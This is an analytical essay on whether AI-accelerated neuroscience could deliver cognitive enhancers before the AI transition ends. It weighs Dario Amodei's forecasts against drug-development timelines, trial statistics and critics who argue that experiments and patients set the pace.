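# Will AI speed up neuroscience enough to produce cognitive enhancers, and would they come in time?

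## What a cognitive enhancer is, and how long a new drug takes today

A cognitive enhancer is a drug or other intervention that improves memory, attention or reasoning in people who are not ill. Caffeine is the most familiar example. Others include prescription stimulants, when healthy students take them before an exam, and experimental methods such as electrical brain stimulation. Interest in stronger enhancers has grown as AI has advanced, because some AI developers forecast that advanced AI will produce a century's worth of progress in neuroscience in five to ten years and improve human cognition in the process.

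The AI transition is the period when AI goes from assisting human experts to outperforming them, and when people make the main decisions about how to control it. An enhancer that reaches those people before the period ends could help them make better decisions. A later one may still benefit its users, but it won't have influenced the transition.

### Three different goals

Forecasts about AI and the brain often fail to distinguish three goals that call for different drugs. Treating a brain disease means restoring or protecting a function that illness damages, for example by reducing seizures in epilepsy or slowing decline in Alzheimer's disease. Relieving everyday lapses means keeping a tired or distracted person close to their own rested level, as caffeine does, and modafinil, which doctors prescribe for the sleep disorder narcolepsy. Raising the reasoning ability of healthy people would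 mean enabling well-rested adults to solve problems that are beyond them even at their usual best.

A drug that achieves one of these goals may not achieve the others. One that clears a harmful protein from a diseased brain may have nothing to clear in a healthy one, and a pill that keeps a night-shift worker alert does not improve how well that worker thinks when rested. Forecasts of cures for Alzheimer's disease or depression could therefore come true without healthy people becoming better at reasoning.

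The goals also differ in how researchers would measure success. Every drug trial needs an endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the drug works. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, separates clinical endpoints, which record how a patient feels, functions or survives, from surrogate endpoints, biological markers that predict such a benefit and that researchers can measure sooner. In osteoporosis, for example, the clinical endpoint is a broken bone and a possible surrogate is bone density. Teslo puts the effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate at 12 years. For epilepsy, researchers can count seizures, and for drowsiness, they can time reactions. For reasoning, the obvious endpoint is a test score, but people who score higher may not make better decisions at work.

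Researchers report the result of such a trial as an effect size. This is the average score in the drug group minus the average in the placebo group, which takes a dummy pill, divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. On an IQ scale 1 SD is 15 points, so an effect size of 0.2 is 3 points, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Smaller effects require larger trials. Under the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect size, or 64 for an effect of 0.5 and 400 for an effect of 0.2.

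### From a target to the first human dose

Drug development begins with a biological target, usually a protein whose activity researchers hope to change. Researchers, mostly in universities, can spend many years gathering evidence for a target before any company commits money to it. The company's chemists then screen large collections of compounds for any that act on the target. They modify the most promising ones until they have a molecule that is potent and stable and that the body can absorb. A brain drug must also get through the blood–brain barrier, the lining of the brain's blood vessels that keeps most substances out. Researchers then test the molecule in animals to find out which doses do harm and which organs they harm first.

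*Getting pharmaceutical* reports an older industry benchmark in which a drug takes a median of more than 13 years to get from the start of a project to the market, with about 4 years before human testing begins and about 9 after. The benchmark does not break down the 4 years into finding a target, finding a molecule and testing its safety in animals. For brain drugs, Scientific American's *A Dearth of New Meds* gives 6 to 10 years of preclinical work and a total of about 18 years. Part of the difference may come from when each count starts, since the longer figure includes preclinical research as well as testing.

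Many candidate therapies are never tested in humans. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) traced 367 therapies, not all of them drugs, from their first published animal experiment. Of the 281 that had had at least ten years to progress, 50% reached a human study, 40% reached a randomised trial (one that assigns patients to treatment or comparison by chance) and 5% were approved. Only 16 therapies in the sample were for mental disorders, and none of those were approved. For therapies that reached each stage, the median time from the first animal study was 5 years to any human study, 7 to a randomised trial and 10 to approval. The 10-year figure is shaky because only 14 therapies in the whole set had been approved.

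Predictive validity is how well a result in cells, animals or a computer model forecasts the result in people. Ineichen and colleagues found it surprisingly good on one measure, with positive results in animals and in human studies agreeing 86% of the time. The approval rate can still be only 5% because the human studies included small pilots and case series. The team suspects that both the animal work and the early human trials were weakly designed, so their positive results can agree even when the drug doesn't work.

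### Human trials and review

Human testing usually has three phases. Phase 1 trials give the drug to a few dozen people, traditionally healthy volunteers, to establish its safety and dose. Phase 2 trials look for signs of an effect, typically in a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials seek proof of benefit in large groups, often thousands of people. The company then submits its evidence to a regulator, which decides whether the company may sell the drug. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

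*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a paper from the data company Citeline, gives the newest full set of success rates for drug development. It covers 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, where a programme is one drug for one disease. Of the programmes entering each stage, 47.3% passed Phase 1, 28.0% Phase 2, 55.0% Phase 3 and 91.8% regulatory review. At these rates, of 1,000 programmes that start Phase 1, about 473 go on to Phase 2, 132 to Phase 3 and 73 to a regulator, and 67 (6.7%) are approved.

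Drugs are most likely to fail in phase 2 because it is often the first serious test of whether acting on the target has the expected effect. But the phase 1 pass rate has also dropped, from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this to companies enrolling patients earlier and looking for signs of effect immediately, which lets them drop weak drugs before the expensive trials.

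*Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years from first human study to approval for 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. *Accelerating Drug Development* (Smith, Hart and colleagues), from IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells data on them, found the same median for drugs that won their first approval anywhere in the world between 2020 and 2024. A quarter of the drugs in this second sample took roughly 11 years or more. That sample left out COVID-19 products, whose development was unusually fast.

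A broader measure, the median length of "end-to-end" clinical development, rose to 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). It had fallen from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an IQVIA executive. The time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that idle time between trials grew by three months over the same year. A good part of the decade therefore goes on finding volunteers and waiting for companies to decide what to do next.

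Some drugs move much faster. Brown and colleagues report that osimertinib, for lung cancer, went from first human test to approval in 984 days, and elexacaftor, for cystic fibrosis, in 1,043. Elexacaftor was its maker's fourth approval for the disease, and each of the earlier products had spent more than 2,000 days in human testing. Sotorasib, another lung cancer drug, took about 2.8 years, according to Smith and colleagues. The FDA approved it on the basis of tumour shrinkage, a surrogate endpoint that doctors can see on a scan within months.

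### How brain drugs compare

Brain drugs have a reputation for taking longer to develop and failing more often than other drugs. There is evidence for both, but the size of the difference depends on the period studied and which drugs they are compared with.

Few drugs that enter human testing are approved. *CNS Drugs Take Longer to Develop and Have Lower Success Rates* (2014), from Tufts CSDD, a drug-development research centre at Tufts University, followed drugs that entered human testing between 1995 and 2007. It found that 6.2% of drugs acting on the central nervous system (CNS) were approved, against 13.3% of all others. Chancellor's figures for 2014–2023 are more mixed, with success rates of 5.3% for neurology and 8.8% for psychiatry, against an average of 6.7%.

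*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) puts the success rate for 2000–2015 at 15.0% for brain drugs and 13.8% for all drugs. Without cancer drugs, which are numerous and fail very often, the average for all other drugs is 20.9%. These rates depend heavily on the method. Wong and colleagues followed each programme along its whole path and, where records showed a Phase 1 and a Phase 3 trial but nothing between, assumed that the drug had passed Phase 2. When they instead multiplied the observed pass rates of the separate phases, as most earlier studies had, the rate for all drugs fell from 13.8% to 6.9%. Comparing rates from different studies is therefore an unreliable way to identify trends. Comparisons within each study are safer, and they show brain drugs doing worse than most drugs outside cancer, with psychiatry in Chancellor's data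 as a partial exception.

A fair number of brain drugs also fail at the approval stage, after their makers have judged the evidence good enough to submit. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 103 applications for brain drugs from 1995 to 2014 and found that 29 had ended in rejection or withdrawal, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

The most detailed source on development time is Tufts CSDD's *CNS drugs take 20% longer to develop and to approve* (2018), which covers 509 drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2017, 57 of them for the brain. Over the whole period, brain drugs spent 20% longer in human testing than other drugs. They spent 36% longer among approvals in 2000–05 and 41% longer in 2006–11, but 6% less time in 2012–17, at 6.6 years against 7.0. Their review remained slower, at 16.5 months against 10.5. Trials and review together took about 8 years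 for both groups in 2012–17, so the claim that brain drugs take longer rests mainly on older approvals.

One catch is that these averages include only drugs that won approval. Alzheimer's drugs made up 13% of brain-drug approvals in the first half of the period and none in the second, so the later average leaves out the years companies spent on failed Alzheimer's candidates. The mix of diseases also affects the average. Trials and review together took a mean of 8.2 years for antipsychotics and 12.6 for multiple sclerosis drugs, probably in part because psychotic symptoms can respond to treatment within weeks, while multiple sclerosis progresses over years.

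These figures are all for drugs that treat illnesses. Tufts CSDD attributes the slow progress of brain drugs to poor understanding of the underlying biology and a shortage of good endpoints. A drug to improve reasoning in healthy people would face both problems, and its developers would have less past experience to learn from.

### A baseline calendar

The calendar below is for a brain drug that succeeds. The 4 years before human testing come from the industry benchmark. The 7 years of trials and 1.5 years of review are rounded from the Tufts CSDD figures for 2012–17. Together they total 8.5 years, close to the 8.3-year median that Brown and colleagues and Smith and colleagues found for drugs of all kinds. The split of the 7 years among the three phases is an assumption that gives the larger trials more time. The first survival rate comes from Ineichen and colleagues, and the rest are Chancellor's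 rates for all drugs.

| Step | Years | Years since start | Share that goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, molecule and animal safety | 4 | 4 | about 50% of therapies tested in animals |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 8 | 28% |
| Phase 3 and preparing the application | 3 | 11 | 55% |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 | 12.5 | 92% |

The total starts when a company picks a target, so it excludes any years of basic research needed to find one. With the longer preclinical times in Scientific American, the total would be closer to 18 years.

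The timeline also depends on the first candidate working, which it usually does not. If 6.7% of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market, a developer would need about ten candidates in Phase 1 at once for an even chance that at least one succeeds, assuming their outcomes are independent. Ten molecules aimed at the same wrong target would all fail. A developer who tests candidates one at a time loses about four years of human testing on each one that fails at the end of Phase 2.

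## The case that AI will fit a century of neuroscience into a decade

The most detailed argument that AI could transform brain research is Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and he worked in biology and neuroscience before moving into AI. His central prediction is that AI will let researchers make 50 to 100 years of ordinary biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He expects the same speedup in neuroscience, for the same reasons. He warns that his predictions are guesses and could easily be wrong.

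### When the clock starts

Amodei counts the 5 to 10 years from when "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. It can do anything a person could do from a computer, such as ordering materials or telling lab staff which experiment to run, and can work on its own for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. Its developer can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

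In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he left that debate out of the essay. His forecast therefore depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, the century of progress should be complete between 2033 and 2038, and if it arrives in 2040, between 2045 and 2050. Someone who expects powerful AI to take decades could accept his whole argument about biology and still expect no new enhancer soon.

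Many sceptical biologists say that AI can analyse data but can't produce more of it or improve its quality. Amodei replies that they are thinking of a tool for data analysis, while the AI he defines would act as a virtual biologist, designing experiments, getting robots or people to run them and inventing new ways of measuring things. He considers AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a narrow proof of principle.

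### Why discoveries could come ten times faster

Amodei begins by arguing that extra intelligence is of limited use without other resources, just as extra pilots are no use to an air force without planes. In biology, clean data is scarce and experiments are slow, because cells grow at a fixed speed and animal experiments can take months. Living systems are also so complex that it is hard to change one part in a predictable way. He expects these limits to hold AI back at first, but thinks AI might later find ways around them, for example by developing a test in cells that replaces a slow experiment in animals.

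He thinks a tenfold gain is possible anyway because a few discoveries matter far more than the rest. By his estimate, scientists make about one major discovery a year, and together these drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many are tools or methods. His examples include CRISPR, which lets researchers edit genes, and optogenetics, which lets them make neurons fire by shining light on them. Such tools let many other researchers see or change things they couldn't before. He argues that if major discoveries came ten times as often, most other progress in biology and medicine would follow.

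Amodei then argues that talent limits these discoveries more than money or laboratory time does. He points out that a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. He adds that many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took about another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects also often start small and unpromising, without heavy funding. He concludes that scientists who were better at connecting what biologists already know could make hundreds more such discoveries.

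The evidence for this step is thin. Amodei gives no data for his figures of one discovery a year and half of all progress, and a list of famous successes leaves out equally clever ideas that failed in the laboratory. Researchers who succeed once also attract more money and staff, so repeated success doesn't reflect skill alone. Even the CRISPR example supports him only in part. Some of the delay ended when researchers compared DNA databases and noticed that the odd bacterial sequences matched viral DNA, which a tireless AI might have spotted sooner. But biologists then had to show by experiment that the sequences protect bacteria from those viruses, and work out which molecules do the cutting, and faster thinking would have helped less with that work.

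### Why not a hundred times faster

Amodei thinks that many discoveries, perhaps most, are independent of one another, so AI could pursue a large number of them at once. Others depend on earlier ones, because researchers may need one tool to build the next. He expects AI to speed up progress tenfold rather than a hundredfold, because some experiments can't be designed until researchers have learned from earlier ones. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years in one.

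These two views are compatible, though they seem to conflict because both would require research to go at least 100 times faster. The number of discoveries per year is different from the time each one takes. Suppose every discovery requires four years of experiments that nobody can speed up. A hundred parallel projects would produce 100 discoveries after four years, and a thousand would produce 1,000, but neither group would produce any sooner. A goal that depends on three such discoveries in sequence would take 12 years, however many projects are running.

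Compression would therefore help most if a cognitive enhancer needed only one missing discovery, such as the right target. It would help less if researchers first had to invent a way to record living human brains in detail, then learn from the recordings how reasoning works, then look for a target. Amodei does not say which he expects.

Optogenetics shows how long it can take to turn a tool into a treatment. The technique dates from the mid-2000s, but GESDA's *Cognitive Enhancement*, a forecast from a Swiss foundation that tracks emerging science, puts the first approved optogenetic treatments for people at its ten-year horizon. That would be a gap of about 30 years.

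### Four routes into the brain

Amodei expects AI to speed up neuroscience along four routes, and he hopes they will reinforce one another. The most conventional is molecular biology, chemistry and genetics. Many existing drugs alter alertness, perception or mood by acting on neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. He thinks AI can help researchers invent many more such drugs.

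Another route is to measure and control the brain in finer detail. Researchers can already use optogenetics and implanted probes to record from neurons and change their activity in live animals. More ambitious ideas include molecular "ticker tapes", which would record when large numbers of neurons fired. Amodei's own neuroscience work was on probes for studying small groups of neurons.

Amodei also expects insights from AI itself to help. Artificial neural networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, and he argues that both raise the same question of how large networks of simple units perform complex computations. He reports that neuroscientists found in mice a computational mechanism that AI researchers had first found in AI systems. AI research has also shown that a simple training goal and a lot of data can produce very complex behaviour. He regards this as a high-level explanation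 of intelligence and suspects that neuroscientists have not fully absorbed it.

The last route is behavioural. AI could help psychologists develop new therapies and help patients keep to existing ones. Amodei also imagines an AI coach that studies a person's interactions with others and helps that person become more effective. Such a coach might improve people's decisions without changing their brains' underlying abilities, and it might not need years of human trials first.

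### What Amodei predicts for cognition

Amodei makes separate predictions for brain disease, everyday lapses and the reasoning ability of healthy people. His arguments are strongest for disease and weakest for reasoning ability.

| Goal | Amodei's prediction | Reason he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Treating brain disease | Most mental illness "can probably be cured" | Human researchers would be on track to do this within 100 years even without AI |
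| Relieving everyday lapses | Problems such as poor focus and drowsiness "will also be solved" | Caffeine, modafinil and Ritalin already help, and many more such drugs probably exist |
| Raising reasoning ability | Better cognitive function across the board is "probably also possible" | No separate reason |

For mental illness, Amodei first guesses what human researchers would achieve in a century without AI, then argues that AI would bring those achievements forward. For cognition, he never estimates how much smarter a century of ordinary neuroscience would make people, in IQ points or any other measure, so there is no definite gain to bring forward. His most direct statement is that "it is probably also possible to improve various cognitive functions across the board," which comes at the end of a passage mostly about moments of inspiration, love and peace.

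The drugs Amodei mentions, caffeine, modafinil and Ritalin (a stimulant for attention disorders), suggest modest gains. He infers that researchers have missed many similar drugs and that there may be new kinds of treatment, such as targeted light or magnetic fields. He looks forward to a time when everyone can get their brain to "behave a bit better". Tired or distracted people would welcome that, but it is a much smaller gain than better reasoning in rested adults.

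In his closing summary he goes further, writing that AI-accelerated neuroscience is likely to "greatly expand" human cognitive and emotional abilities. He does not explain how he gets from "probably possible" to "likely", or from "a bit better" to "greatly". Anyone who cites the essay as a forecast that people will become much smarter is relying on this one sentence.

He comes closest to describing a mechanism for a large change when he discusses conditions such as psychopathy, which may reflect differences in brain structure. He wonders whether researchers could return the adult brain to an earlier, more plastic state and then reshape it. He says he is very uncertain about this, though his instinct is optimistic. He also discusses embryo screening, but as a way to prevent mental illness, and it could only affect people not yet born. He thinks mind uploading, which means running a copy of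 a person's brain as software, will probably take longer than 5 to 10 years.

### Trials that take a year

More discoveries would not be enough to deliver drugs within a decade if each drug still needed 8.5 years of human trials and review. Amodei responds that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need very large trials to weigh the benefit against the harm, and regulators then face a difficult decision.

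He argues that everything goes faster when a drug works very well. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators cleared in 9 months and, he thinks, could arguably have cleared in about 2. A highly effective drug, he therefore thinks, might take about a year from start to finish. With many drugs in testing at once and a few attempts at each problem, the work would fit comfortably into 5 to 10 years. Better animal and cell models, or even simulations, could reduce the number of attempts. He also suggests that AI might help improve the trial system or set up jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

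Amodei's point about trial size is statistically sound. Researchers need 16 people in each group to detect an effect of 1 SD, but 400 to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. Finding 32 volunteers takes far less time than finding 800, which matters because enrolment alone now takes companies longer than the year Amodei allows.

However, a trial with 16 people in each group can't show whether a drug harms one user in a thousand, or whether harm appears after two years of daily use. The vaccine example is also an imperfect guide to enhancers, because vaccine trials count infections, which accumulate quickly during a pandemic, and a trial of reasoning has no equally clear event to count.

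Amodei's one-year figure is for drugs with dramatic effects, but for everyday cognition he expects brains to work "a bit better". By his own account, drugs with small effects take a long time to test, so the figure may not apply to the drugs that would produce this improvement.

His timetable depends heavily on which figure is right. Suppose a developer tests three candidates one after another, and the first two fail at the end of Phase 2. On the baseline calendar, human testing and review would take 4 years for each failure and 8.5 years for the success, a total of 16.5 years. If each attempt took one year, the same sequence would take 3 years.

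### What Amodei has said since

In February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gave roughly even odds that powerful AI would arrive within one to three years, and at least 95% that it would arrive within ten. If the shorter range is right, the accelerated research would start between 2027 and 2029 and complete a century of progress between 2032 and 2039.

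He told Patel that powerful AI would be only the "starting gun". Researchers would still have to make the biological discoveries, companies to manufacture the drugs, and regulators to approve them. He recalled that COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio after 50 years with a vaccine. He said trials would be much faster than today but "not infinitely fast".

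Amodei also raised a problem that the essay barely discusses. If AI greatly increases the number of new drugs, he said, the approval pipeline "will get jammed up". A year might be enough for one outstanding drug that has regulators' full attention, as the COVID vaccines did, but that is less plausible for hundreds of drugs competing for reviewers and volunteers. His solution is to simplify rules designed for drugs that barely work, because he expects the new ones to be clearly safe and effective. That argument fails if AI produces more drugs but not better ones.

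In July he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limitations of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around research. This is consistent with the essay, which predicts that pace only after powerful AI arrives. But a smarter model would not by itself change how laboratories are equipped or how their staff work.

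Anthropic's projects show the same gap between present work and long-term aims. Its partnerships with the Allen Institute, known for its maps of the brain's cells, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute use AI agents to analyse and annotate data and to coordinate research, according to Fortune (2026). In the longer term, the company wants to make the whole process of life sciences research and development ten times faster, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026).

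That goal differs from Amodei's prediction in the essay of ten times as many major discoveries per year, which could happen even if each drug took as long as before. Shortening the timeline tenfold would cut the baseline calendar from 12.5 years to 15 months. Bristol Myers Squibb, a drug company that uses Claude, aims to cut its development cycle times by 30%, according to MedCity News (2026). A 30% cut to the whole baseline calendar would leave almost 9 years.

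Amodei's public statements about disease have become more confident. In August he wrote on X that "it will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years", quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*. He was replying to critics who found his public messages about AI too negative, and he said he expected early signs of progress from Anthropic's biology work in the coming months, according to Business Today.

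In November, around the time of Anthropic's first public share sale, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as NDTV reports. In the essay, he had written that most mental illness could "probably" be cured, and had counted the years from the arrival of powerful AI, but in November he appears to have counted from the present. The two claims are consistent if he believes that powerful AI is about to arrive, though the slowdown in AI development that he called for in September could delay it. The newer claim is also stronger because a disease becomes a relic only after a cure has reached almost everyone who needs it. In February, he had used polio to show how hard it can be to reach everyone.

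These later forecasts are about curing disease. The passage CBS News quotes from Anthropic's share prospectus is too, and it names cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. So Amodei's growing confidence about cures is no evidence that he has become more confident about making healthy people better at reasoning.

### Forecasts from others

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, has suggested that AI could compress a decade of drug discovery into weeks and could help to cure all diseases within a decade, according to NDTV. His main evidence is AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. The claim about weeks covers only the search for a promising drug. In the baseline calendar, that search and animal testing together take the first 4 of 12.5 years, so even an instant search would leave most of the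 wait. Developing an enhancer also requires first knowing which protein to target. Chemists can use a protein's structure to design a molecule that acts on it, but they can't tell from the structure whether this would improve anyone's reasoning.

OpenAI argues that biomedical discovery is slowing and that AI has begun to revive it. It notes that the cost of developing a drug doubles roughly every nine years and that clinical trials now take nearly 7.5 years on average. It wants to reduce the burden of cancer, heart disease, stroke and diabetes.

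Alex Zhavoronkov is the founder and chief executive of Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to design drugs. In William Leonard Pickard's August 2024 *Q&A* for a health-law centre at Harvard, he argued that drugs for degenerative brain disease and drugs for cognitive enhancement face the same obstacle, a lack of good data. Doctors can't safely remove tissue from a healthy living brain, so researchers have to rely on animals, which are very different from people, and on samples taken after death from brains that had already been deteriorating.

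Zhavoronkov hopes to get around this by studying ageing. Every organism has an age, so researchers can train an AI model to predict age using data from many species and tissues. The genes that matter most to the prediction then become possible drug targets. For enhancement, he thinks the easiest approach is to compare people who have dementia with people who don't, look for targets in the differences, and use AI to design molecules that can cross the blood–brain barrier. Brain implants might eventually let researchers see directly how such a drug affects the brain.

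The approach is better suited to restoring lost abilities than to exceeding normal ones, because it looks for what has gone wrong in diseased brains. It could still help older people regain some of their memory, and many people in senior positions are old enough to benefit.

Zhavoronkov was much more cautious than Amodei about timing. He said that Insilico had no effective brain or ageing drug, that its ageing model could not yet support a large neurological programme, and that the company would need a few years before starting one with new targets. He also said that any such drug would have to go through the standard approval process. If the programme began in 2027 and followed the baseline calendar, its first drug would reach the market around 2039. He estimated that the US National Institutes of Health spent over $60 billion on degenerative brain disease between 1990 and 2023, and pointed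 out that there was still no good enough model of Alzheimer's.

GESDA's forecast sets out what researchers expect over the next 25 years. Within about five years, they expect AI models that combine recordings from many people to read emotional and cognitive states more accurately. At ten years, they expect working digital models of well-understood parts of the brain, such as the primate visual cortex, and implants that can relieve pain and manage mood. At 25 years, they expect cognitive enhancement through implants made of soft materials that the body tolerates, and through brain–computer interfaces with millions of electrodes. None of the milestones is a pill that makes healthy people better at reasoning. GESDA puts major breakthroughs in the basic understanding of cognition about a decade away, and in decoding the brain and linking it to artificial systems 12 to 15 years away.

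These estimates partly show what neuroscience would achieve without powerful AI, which Amodei's argument leaves out, although GESDA already assumes that researchers will use AI to analyse brain data. If powerful AI made all of this work ten times faster, the 25-year milestones would take 2.5 years. Some steps are unlikely to speed up that much. GESDA warns that new implant materials are slow to introduce because they need extensive testing and approval. Even if every step did speed up tenfold, the resulting technology would require brain surgery, which far fewer healthy people would accept than a pill.

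### Commercial interests

Most of these forecasters stand to gain if people believe them. Anthropic sells Claude to drug companies and has launched Claude Science, a product for researchers. In June 2026 it announced its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases, partly to build credibility with those customers, according to R&D World. It has also bought the biotech start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, appointed the chief executive of the drug company Novartis to its board and built a laboratory for physical experiments, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Amodei made his most confident remarks about disease when the company was seeking, or had just won, new shareholders. The timing doesn't show that he was insincere, and he has a personal reason to care about faster cures, since his father died of hepatitis C a few years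 before effective drugs became available. In the 2024 essay, he also acknowledged that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits.

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI sells AI models, and Zhavoronkov's company sells drug-discovery software and develops drugs. GESDA sells neither AI models nor drugs, although the scientists whose opinions it collects may benefit from interest in their fields. It forecasts that cognitive enhancement is about 25 years away.

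## The case that experiments and patients set the pace

Amodei expects human trials to take about a year once AI designs much better drugs. In her reply to his interview with Patel, Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to increase the number of clinical trials, argues that he conflates a trial's chance of success with its speed. Better drugs designed by AI could raise the chance of success without changing the speed, which depends on how quickly a company can recruit patients, satisfy regulators and ship supplies to hospitals, and on how long the drug takes to help or harm people.

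Amodei's supporters could answer that trials would become a formality if almost every new drug worked. Teslo rejects this because trials also produce knowledge. Large Phase 3 trials mainly confirm that a drug is safe and effective, but in small early trials researchers also learn how the drug behaves in the human body and how the disease responds. AI models would need a great deal of this human data to predict results with near certainty, and most of today's models learn from cell and animal data instead. Developers can get the human data only by running trials, so the pace of trials limits how fast their models can improve.

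### The osteoporosis example

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, the loss of bone that mostly affects women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it. Rats lose bone in much the same way when their ovaries are removed, and a drug's effect in these rats reliably predicts its effect in women. About 84% of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with an average of about 58% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, which suggests that companies need more than good candidates.

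Teslo blames the cost of proving that a drug prevents fractures. Fractures are rare and unpredictable even among people at high risk, so companies have to wait for enough fractures to occur. A Phase 3 trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

The more effective a drug is, the smaller or shorter its trial can be. Suppose 3% of people on the existing treatment break a bone within three years. Under the usual statistical standards, a trial of a drug that prevents a quarter of those fractures needs about 7,100 people in each group. A drug that prevents half of them needs about 1,500, and one that prevents them all needs about 260. Because the trial needs a certain number of fractures, the company could instead follow three times as many people for one year. A perfect drug would then need about 1,600 volunteers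 in total, as long as it protected bone from the first day. Trial speed therefore depends more on drug quality than Teslo suggests. Amodei is right about drugs with dramatic effects, while Teslo's account fits drugs that are only somewhat better than existing ones.

High costs may not be the only reason companies left the field. Cheap older drugs already prevent many fractures, so the market for a new one is smaller. But Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that private research investment was 112% higher in blood cancers than in solid tumours. The FDA accepted quick surrogate endpoints for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers and about half in solid tumours. By the study's estimate, bringing a therapy to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, such as how easily doctors can take samples, so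 trial length may not explain the whole gap in investment.

Emilia Javorsky, whom the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes, gives antibiotics as another case where better science would not be enough. Doctors must use new antibiotics sparingly to avoid breeding resistant bacteria, so companies can't sell enough of them to make a profit.

Trials of a cognitive enhancer would avoid part of the problem with osteoporosis trials, because researchers can give every volunteer a reasoning test on a day they choose instead of waiting for a rare event. The comparison fits better when the question is whether years of daily use cause harm, or whether people with higher scores go on to make better decisions.

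### Slow cells and missing data

Biologists also spend much of their time waiting long before human trials begin. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, an essay published by Asimov Press in response to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Niko McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but argues that many of the limits on biology are biophysical rather than computational. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week. The gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best, but human cells divide about once a day, so a single human cell needs about ten days to become a thousand.

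Ray Chen, who runs the life science unit of the laboratory company GenScript, makes a similar comparison in The Business Times' *AI's billions and slick pledges heap pressure on pharma veterans*. Programmers and biologists both design something, build it, learn from the result and try again, but programmers get results much sooner. If a laboratory cycle took three days of thinking and seven days of growing cells, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would shorten it only from ten days to seven.

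McCarty is also concerned that biologists can predict so little without doing the experiment. They can't reliably say whether a gene from a common laboratory plant will produce a working protein in *E. coli*, and they don't know what hundreds of that bacterium's own genes do. More than a hundred scientists are trying to build a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace some experiments, but they first need far more measurements of real cells.

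In a 2025 episode of their medical podcast *Hard Drugs*, Saloni Dattani and Jacob Trefethen discussed *We Still Can't Predict Much of Anything in Biology*, an essay by the computational biologist Claus Wilke. Wilke recalls earlier papers that gave the impression that scientists had solved the design of new protein shapes by 2003 and the design of enzymes by 2008. Both are still active areas of research, and biologists may find that no method works well on the protein they are studying. He thinks researchers have mostly applied AI where data were plentiful and success was likely, as with proteins that dissolve in water. Many brain drugs act on proteins embedded in cell membranes, which are harder to study.

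Newer tools may still succeed even though claims about older software were premature. In *AI After Drug Development*, an interview with *Asterisk* magazine, Abhishaike Mahajan partly defends BindCraft, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. Before it existed, researchers generated hundreds of thousands of random protein fragments and used AlphaFold to pick the most promising. Mahajan considers BindCraft transformative for targets that biologists already know well. He adds that newer models can also design binders for GPCRs, a family of membrane proteins that includes the targets of many psychiatric drugs.

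AlphaFold had advantages that are rare in biology. An August 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that its developers could train it on a huge, standardised collection of protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. The developers also knew exactly what the program should produce, and laboratories could check its answers. Nobody has a comparable collection of records showing how changes in neurons alter a person's reasoning.

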